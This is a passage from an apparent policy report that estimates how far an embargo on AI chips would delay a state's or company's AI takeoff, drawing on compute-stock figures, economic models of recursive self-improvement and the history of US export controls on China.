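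| Fuel | Exporting states; a navy that can impose a blockade | Days to weeks for importers with small reserves; little effect on American or Chinese data centres | Spot purchases; coal; nuclear power | Severe for civilians; a blockade of Taiwan stops chips for everyone |
| Electricity from abroad | Neighbouring states | Immediate where imports are large | Domestic plants; rationing of other users | Blackouts for households and industry |
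| Power equipment | United States, Germany and Japan for turbines; China for batteries and components | One to several years, for new sites only | Other makers; other kinds of power plant | Small for turbine makers with long queues; delays to ordinary grid projects |

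## How much computing power the target keeps

Since the target's existing chips keep running after most of the cuts in the table, a simple stock equation gives the compute that remains:

compute next year = compute this year × (1 − loss rate) + domestic production + leakage

The loss rate is the share of chips that fail or are retired by their owners within a year. Domestic production is the chips the target can still make for itself, and leakage is the compute that reaches it despite the embargo. Without an embargo, the equation would also include chips bought from coalition suppliers, a term the embargo tries to bring to zero. The equation covers only hardware, not how much research the target can get out of each chip.

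### The world's stock of AI compute

Analysts usually measure the stock of computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take roughly one or two quarters to start running after they are sold. A target's working compute would therefore keep rising for some months after its supply was cut off, as it installed chips it had already received.

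The stock tripled in 2025. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. So 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable estimate of the growth an embargo would deny an average buyer, and it implies a world stock of at least 50 million at the end of 2026.

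The loss would be larger for the inference compute that automated research needs. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that the stock grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory and better connections to each other, so one Nvidia GB300 has eight times the modelled inference capacity of an H200. The modelled figures are somewhat optimistic, since the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output in a test with the Kimi K3 model. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the next generation should improve capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold. Still, a target that has to keep using old chips would fall behind faster on inference than the H100-equivalent figures suggest.

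### Who has it

Most AI computing power is in the United States. According to an analysis of customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. In an older, partial sample in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of computing performance and China 15%.

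China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This excludes compute they rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at about a third of China's total. With the smuggled chips, China would have had about two million H100-equivalents. The true figure may be higher. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

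Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the developers of the leading models used much less than this.

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
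|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Together these five used about 6.1 million, or 40% to 50% of the compute then in operation. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

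An embargo on a state leaves this wider stock within the government's reach. If 72% of the 20 million chips were in the United States, Washington could in principle give one project about eight times as much compute as OpenAI had, without any new chips. China could also pool its chips, but its whole stock was only slightly larger than OpenAI's share. Pooling is difficult because the chips are of different makes and are spread across many sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so it would hold about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Scattered sites can still run experiments and AI agents, so the difficulty of pooling probably matters less for automated research than for one very large training run.

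A target company may keep much less of its computing power than a target state. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. If those providers joined an embargo, the two companies would lose nearly all their computing power at once, whereas SpaceXAI owns most of the hardware it uses and would keep it. A government in the coalition could also shut down American companies' data centres on its territory. In an embargo on the United States, Nvidia's unsold chips in American warehouses would add to the target's stock, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes such chips from its figures.

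### How long chips last

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the life of an AI chip at several years, though it describes the exact number as controversial. It considers many chips sold in 2023 or earlier to be still in service. Its totals do not subtract retired chips, because retirements make little difference to a stock growing so fast.

Fast growth also means most of the chips are new. If a target's stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old when the embargo begins, and only about 6% is more than three years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the target would lose only that 6% in the first two years of the embargo.

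Some chips also fail early, and an embargoed owner could not order replacements, though it could repair servers with parts from dead ones. It would also have less reason to retire working chips. Owners often do so because newer chips get more work out of the same electricity and floor space, but under an embargo newer chips may not be available. A loss of 10% a year therefore seems a cautious assumption from the target's point of view, and the real figure may well be lower.

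### A worked example

A hypothetical target has 100 units of compute, and its stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Without an embargo, it would have 250 units after one year and 625 after two. Under an embargo, each year it loses 10% of its stock and gains 20 units from domestic production and leakage combined. It would then have 90 + 20 = 110 units after one year and 99 + 20 = 119 after two.

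After two years, the target has less than a fifth of the compute it would have had without the embargo. On its old trend, it would have reached 119 units after ln(1.19) / ln(2.5), or about 0.2 years. It actually takes two years, so the embargo has delayed it by about 1.8 years.

Now suppose the target used 50% of its compute for research before the cut and raises this to 90% afterward. Its research compute after two years is 107 units (90% of 119), compared with 312 without the embargo (50% of 625). Without the embargo, it would have reached 107 units after about 0.8 years, so the embargo delays its research compute by only about 1.2 years.

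The result depends heavily on how many chips the target still gets. This table changes only the annual gain.

| Units gained each year | Total after two years | Delay in total compute | Research compute at a 90% share | Delay in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 2.2 years | 73 | 1.6 years |
| 20 | 119 | 1.8 years | 107 | 1.2 years |
| 50 | 176 | 1.4 years | 158 | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 271 | 0.9 years | 244 | 0.3 years |

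If the target gains no new compute, its total compute is delayed by more than two years, because its stock shrinks below the starting point. If it gains 100 units a year, it has less than half the compute it had expected, but its research is delayed by only about three months.

Small leaks have a modest effect on the delay. Suppose that domestic production and leakage each provide 10 of the 20 units, and the coalition halves the leakage. The target then has about 110 units after two years instead of 119, which adds about a month to the delay. Growth in domestic production matters more. If the target gains 20 units in the first year and 50 in the second, it ends with 149 units, and the delay in research compute falls to about 0.9 years.

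Leakage also matters more to a target with a small stock of computing power. Half a million smuggled H100-equivalents would have added about a quarter to China's stock at the end of 2025, but less than 4% to America's. Under an embargo, the United States would have to rely mainly on what its own factories could produce.

The loss rate has a smaller effect. If no chips fail, the target has 140 units after two years and the delay in total compute is 1.6 years. If 20% of its chips fail each year, it stays at 100 units and the delay is two years. Uncertainty about chip lifetimes changes the delay by only a few months over a two-year embargo, though it matters more in the long run. With a constant gain of 20 units a year and a loss of 10% a year, the stock cannot grow beyond 200 units, because at that level the losses equal the gains.

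The delay also depends on how fast the target's compute is growing, which varies between developers. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. For a target growing at that rate, the same embargo would delay research compute by about 1.5 years instead of 1.2. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the delay would be 0.9 years.

### Moving compute from customers to research

Reallocation helps the target most at the beginning. In the example, raising research's share of compute from 50% to 90% immediately multiplies research compute by 1.8. For about the first eight months of the embargo, the target would have more research compute than if it had kept buying chips and splitting them evenly. But it can make this move only once, so the gap then widens again, and after three years the delay in research compute is about 2.1 years.

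The comparison also assumes that the target would have kept its research share at 50% without an embargo. A developer that believed it was close to a takeoff might have raised the share anyway. In that case, reallocation wouldn't offset the embargo, and the delay would be the full 1.8 years.

Limited evidence on how developers divide their compute suggests that some have already made part of this move. Research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and serving its products used the other half. Much of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a developer short of chips may also be able to save some compute by postponing a large training run.

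Anthropic gives more to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and an estimated 7% at most to free access, leaving at least 66% for training, research and internal use. A year earlier that share was at least 51%. These are shares of cost, but they probably approximate shares of compute.

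A developer in this position has less to gain. Raising research's share of Anthropic's compute from 66% to 90% would increase its research compute by about 36%, equal to around four months of growth at the trend of 2.5-fold a year. The company would have to end free access and cut paid service from 27% of its compute to 10%. Revenue in that half-year was $16.3 billion. If revenue fell in proportion to paid service, the company would lose about $10 billion of revenue every six months, and the remaining $6 billion would not cover its compute bill. It could limit the damage by raising prices and keeping the customers who pay most per unit of compute. It could not easily find spare capacity, because demand already exceeds what it can serve.

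A private developer could therefore sustain such a move only if investors or a government paid for it. A government would probably pay if it thought a decisive advantage was within reach. The sums are small for the United States or China, and an embargoed developer would also save the money it had planned to spend on new chips.

The wider economy would suffer too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, much of it on writing software and handling office work. These customers would have to find another supplier while every developer in the country was short of chips. If the government also took compute from the large technology companies, the loss would affect advertising, search and cloud services. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and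 third-party estimates from mid-2025 suggest that around half of Meta's runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

The United States has far more of this civilian compute to draw on than China, so it could do more to protect its research from an embargo. It could also lose more revenue, because its companies earn much more from AI. A target with many foreign customers might first cut off those in the coalition's countries, which would shift some of the harm to the states that imposed the embargo.

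### Stockpiling before the cut

Developers normally have a good reason not to stockpile chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a developer that buys a year early gets about a third less computing power for its money. An expected embargo removes this reason to wait, because the developer may not be able to buy next year's better chips.

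Even if the target doesn't hoard, its installed base grows during any gap between the announcement and the cut. Suppose the coalition in the worked example announces the embargo six months before it takes effect. If the target keeps growing on trend, it has 158 units on the day of the cut instead of 100. Two years after the announcement, it has about 164 units, and the delay in total compute is 1.5 years instead of 1.8.

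If the target doubles its purchases during those six months, it has about 216 units at the time of the cut and 213 two years after the announcement. The cut then delays its total compute by about 1.2 years. If the target devotes 90% of its stock to research, the cut delays its research compute by only about six months, less than half the delay from an immediate cut.

Doubling purchases may be hard when chips are scarce. The price of renting an AI chip by the hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and a buyer in a hurry would have to outbid others. The chips also need buildings and power, and six months is too short to build a large data centre. The target could instead replace the oldest chips in its existing data centres, or store new ones until a site was ready. Chip sellers would be keen to sell to the target before the embargo began.

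Exports that a government still allows can let the target build up its stock of chips before an embargo, as a warning period does. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined a US rule that allows sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200. It estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips China could make itself in 2026. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100, so a million of them would add roughly half to the stock of computing power China had at the end of 2025. A coalition that expected to impose an embargo within a year or two would have to count these chips as part of the target's stock.

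A single government can keep the target from stocking up before an embargo by announcing it on the day it begins and stopping deliveries of chips already ordered. A coalition has to negotiate first, and the target is likely to hear of the talks. The members could instead agree early on a cap that holds each buyer to its recent rate of purchase. In the example, a cap at the previous year's average would let the target add about 30 units during the six months of notice, compared with 58 if its purchases stayed on trend and 116 if it doubled them.

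A cap on chips would not stop a target from stockpiling the equipment and components needed to make them. China's reported three-year stock of lithography machines adds nothing to its computing power today, but it supports domestic chip production for years after imports are cut off. A stock of high-bandwidth memory would do the same for a shorter time.

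## Whether an AI takeoff needs new chips

Delaying the target's access to new chips matters much less if its existing chips are enough for a takeoff. Economists have studied this by modelling how well research labour can replace compute. Their results differ, largely because nobody outside the AI companies has good data on how much research depends on large experiments.

### How far labour can replace compute

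AI research needs compute to run experiments and labour, human or artificial, to design and interpret them. A production function is a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output per year, K is compute and L is labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

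Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and compute stays at 1, while labour (L) starts at 1 and grows without limit as AI systems take over the research. Output starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which approaches 2 as 0.5/L shrinks towards zero. If σ is 0.9, then ρ is −1/9 and output approaches 0.5^(−9), which is 512. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

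| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

An elasticity just below 1 is not very reassuring, although people often treat 1 as the line between safety and danger. At 0.9, a million-fold increase in labour makes research 88 times as fast, at least until ideas become harder to find. That might be enough for a decisive advantage. At 0.5, the same increase only doubles the speed.

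The ceiling is proportional to compute, because doubling both inputs doubles output. In the previous section's worked example, the target has 119 units of compute after two years of embargo instead of 625, so if σ is below 1, its ceiling is less than a fifth as high as it would have been without the embargo.

### What four developers' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They put the production function into an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

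yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so a rise in A also raises L.

With compute fixed, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1 when σ is above 1, and other research suggests this is possible. When σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

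The estimate of σ comes from what developers bought. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants to keep its costs down buys more compute per researcher, and much more if compute is a good substitute for researchers. So σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

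The baseline specification counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour a strong substitute for compute. The alternative counts near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. This gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

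The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. As the price of compute fell, developers bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to the frontier needed far more compute each year, and its price rose faster than wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without them.

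Neither estimate is strong evidence. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1, though only by about one standard error. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 325.

The estimate for near-frontier experiments is more stable but has a worse problem. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which makes the number of experiments constant and puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression. Using the wrong fraction would do no harm if the true fraction were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it changed over time.

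Even a reliable estimate of σ would describe companies with human staff. A takeoff might involve millions of AI researchers, and σ could be quite different at that scale. The most useful thing to know would be whether small experiments reliably show what will work in the largest models. If they do, a large AI workforce can run many small tests on existing chips; otherwise it will spend most of its time waiting for compute.

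### If capability grows only with compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what happens if compute is the only real constraint on research. They measure an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon at 50% probability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

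The derivation starts from the assumption that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Experimental compute improves the algorithms, but ideas become harder to find as they improve. Algorithms can therefore keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

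Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments take constant shares of total research compute, it follows that:

growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The factor e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, e must have been roughly constant. Capability growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of capability.

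Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether e is constant. Within each family, the models have nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. The researchers estimated most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta having trained Llama models of every size on the same data.

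The relationship holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but flattens slightly at the top of that range. If that flattening is real, compute slowdowns cause longer delays. The test supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but provides no evidence on whether AI labour could replace experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, systems that can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that can do them at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it falls in the years of slower growth.

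An embargo would be harsher than this slowdown, but even in this model progress would not stop at once. Suppose all research compute is frozen when algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year, and β is 1, a value chosen for illustration. After two years, algorithms would be 3.5 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken one year on the old trend. With the paper's estimate of 0.454 for e, the time horizon would grow about 1.8-fold in those two years, compared with nearly 11-fold if it doubled every seven months.

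Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-only takeoff, because neither human nor AI labour limits progress in it. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, and halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume there that the workforce grows only 1.6-fold a year, far less than automation would allow.

Time horizons may also not have grown at a steady rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's updated series, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. Unless compute growth sped up by as much, other factors contributed, perhaps including AI's help with research. The model is a good guide to what an embargo would achieve if compute is the bottleneck, but it can't be used to establish that it is.

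### The case for a takeoff on existing chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI systems able to do all AI research could start a runaway feedback loop without additional chips. The loop would run away only if better algorithms increased the AI workforce faster than ideas became harder to find.

Researchers express this as the return to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each round of improvement provides more than enough research effort for the next, so progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

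*Efficiency vs Capability* collects published estimates of this return. The central values include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. The following table applies these central values to a simple model with fixed compute, full automation and no penalty for parallel work. In each case the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three months, and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000.

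| Return to research | Field | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 15% longer | About 5 years |
| 1.2 | Computer vision | 11% shorter | About 19 months |
| 1.89 | Language models | 28% shorter | About 10 months |

The estimates are too uncertain to establish which of these rows is correct. The range for computer vision runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and the range for chess includes values above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, and their figure is the most worrying of the three. But it comes from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the improvement attributed to research effort may have come from bigger experiments.

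Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles that the simple model leaves out. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires a lot of compute. They reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. They infer that developers could keep speeding up both, so progress could continue to accelerate.

In Whitfill and Wu's model of near-frontier experiments, more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a developer can run at the frontier. An algorithm that halves the compute an experiment needs also makes the best model more capable for its compute, so the frontier moves by the same amount. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Eth and Davidson's workaround succeeds if AI researchers can learn enough from tests at last year's scale.

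There is also evidence that many algorithmic advances help only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the gains to larger scales. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports their estimate that algorithms became about 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that do not depend on scale. A developer with a fixed stock of chips might be able to repeat only the smaller gain.

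*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme version of this problem, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10 and A is 6, capability is 60. Better algorithms can raise it to 100, but once A reaches 10, further gains require more compute. Even a brilliant AI workforce would run into this limit if it had a fixed stock of chips.

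Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. If their stock of compute were fixed, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. DeepSeek's efficiency gains under export controls may be an example. An embargoed developer would probably find some such improvements, but the past record gives little idea of how many exist.

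Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that a software-only takeoff would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from compute and software together. If a takeoff compressed three years of progress this way, the developer could make up a one- or two-year delay within months, unless the coalition had imposed the embargo early enough to delay the takeoff itself.

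### How strong the feedback is now

The returns in the last table matter most once AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while AI does only part of it. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with compute and human labour fixed, is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

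Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at an elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1% increase in research inputs raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. They chose this value because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to continue, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

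Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering does not speed up all of research by the same amount.

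The comparison suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but this conclusion is not robust. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but another cited estimate is tenfold. With tenfold improvement and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

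The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI systems improved greatly. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising, so the effect could pass 15% before anyone measures it. Whether such a measure could trigger an embargo depends on what AI companies disclose.

An acceleration might also be short. If AI improves only one part of the training process, the other parts eventually limit the overall gain, and some parts have little room for improvement. Software that uses chips at 50% of their potential can become at most twice as efficient. METR found signs of this limit when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors gained about 1% for every $2,500 and did not run out of ideas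 as quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the two channels that *Efficiency vs Capability* separates, AI's share of research tasks and its efficiency on them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. If only AI's share grows, the developer has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks. A takeoff therefore requires a return above 1 on both.

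The central estimate of the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, divided by that of research labour, 0.86. Both rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The return on capability is higher, at 3.45, because longer time horizons rapidly reduce the share of work that only humans can do. In the paper's calibration, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

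The paper drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on how the ranges were chosen, so it is not the probability of a takeoff. The model also omits a major obstacle, the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which an embargo would be most likely to restrict. It includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The 49% is best read as the share of sampled cases in which AI labour would be sufficient for a takeoff if experiments were not a bottleneck.

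Neither of the paper's conditions depends on the size of the chip stock. A target with half as many chips would run fewer AI researchers and progress more slowly, but the returns would be the same. In this model, an embargo can therefore delay a takeoff but not prevent it. To prevent it, a government would have to slow efficiency gains, and at the central estimate, reducing the return by about 6% would be enough. But an embargo gives the target more reason to pursue efficiency.

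### How fast the loop can turn

Many models of takeoff treat improvement as continuous, so growth can become infinitely fast within a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objects that each trip around the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. Growth can become infinitely fast by some date only if the loop runs infinitely many times before then. That requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite.

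He illustrates this with an older model in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers complete the next in one year and the one after that in six months. The total time approaches four years, when computers in the model become infinitely fast. An embargo would end this particular loop because each doubling requires a new generation of chips.

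Software loops would continue, and their lengths vary greatly. An AI agent can rewrite the program that controls it within seconds, but such changes are probably a small part of progress and soon run out. Better methods of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take months to develop. Ord thinks each loop has a minimum length, so growth would accelerate while the loops got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

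A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be fast enough to threaten a coalition. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last by some measure, and generation time falls from six months to three. Growth then rises from fourfold to 16-fold a year. With a minimum generation time of one month, growth could reach about 4,000-fold a year. Either of the faster rates could give the target a decisive advantage, depending on what the measure means in practice.

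An embargo may keep generation time long by fixing the developer's stock of chips. A developer that can still buy chips can shorten a training run by using more of them. An embargoed developer can do so only by making the run more efficient, training a smaller model or taking chips from other work. Ord's argument therefore somewhat supports the view that compute limits the speed of a takeoff, even if it does not determine whether one happens.

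He also notes that most of these models measure the efficiency of AI labour, not its intelligence. They could underestimate a takeoff, since AI researchers could also become better at choosing ideas. They could also overestimate it, because even unlimited AI labour of today's kind might fail at tasks where nobody can easily check the result.

### If chip supply stops before, during or after automation

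None of these papers models an embargo, but their equations can be applied to one. The table assumes that the target keeps its existing chips and gets no more.

| Model | Supply stops before AI automates research | Supply stops while AI does part of it | Supply stops after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is the only constraint | Progress slows greatly within two years | The same, because labour does not limit progress | The same, if compute is still the constraint |
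| Elasticity near zero | More human researchers achieve little | AI researchers add little without more experiments | No takeoff, however many AI researchers there are |
| Elasticity well above 1 | Hiring makes up part of the loss | AI labour replaces more of the missing compute | Takeoff if φ + λ exceeds 1 |
| Feedback threshold of 15% per index point | Progress slows | No takeoff at 9%; acceleration if the effect passes 15% | Takeoff while the condition holds, perhaps only briefly |
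| Software returns above 1 | Automation arrives later | Takeoff becomes possible as automation nears completion | Takeoff on existing chips |
| Separate efficiency and capability conditions | AI takes over tasks more slowly | Takeoff in 49% of simulations, if experiments are no obstacle | Outside the model |
| Minimum generation time | Training cycles stay long | Cycles shorten until they reach the minimum | Fast exponential growth, then a plateau |

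The models' predictions are most similar for an early cut in chip supply. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates imply that algorithms account for only about 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional compute for the rest. A target that loses its chip supply before AI can automate research would therefore take longer to build the systems that could start a takeoff, even if Eth and Davidson are right about what happens afterwards.

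The effect of a cut is hardest to predict during partial automation. With ten times the research labour and fixed compute, output in the first table is 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.3 at an elasticity of 2. That difference is large enough to decide whether AI labour makes up for the lost chips, but existing estimates of the elasticity are too poor to settle the question. A coalition acting at this stage would therefore have to do so without knowing how much experiments matter.

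After full automation, an embargo stops the takeoff only if experiments or training runs are a severe bottleneck. Otherwise the coalition can only slow it, and has little time to do so. In the last section's example, the target makes up for the missing chips for about eight months by moving compute from customers to research. An embargo that had begun two years before automation would cut the target's research compute to about a third of what it would otherwise have been. If AI labour grows in proportion to compute and none is wasted on duplicated work, research that would have taken four months would then take about a year.

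## What the controls on China have done since 2022

Any estimate of how long an embargo would delay a takeoff depends on how much compute still reaches the target. The best evidence on this comes from the American export controls on China, which began in 2022. They are much weaker than a full embargo, and they have changed so often that they hardly count as a single policy. They have also affected legal imports, smuggling and rental, Chinese chipmaking, and Chinese models in quite different ways.

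### The rules and their reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the original rules on 7 October 2022. The rules banned sales to China of chips above certain performance limits, including Nvidia's H100, and were also meant to keep Chinese factories from making equivalents. American makers of chipmaking tools, such as Applied Materials, had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines immediately. China complained to the World Trade Organization and later restricted its exports of some critical minerals.

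Nvidia responded to the limits with the H800, a modified H100 for the Chinese market. BIS banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the press had reported this plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, plenty of time to stockpile HBM.

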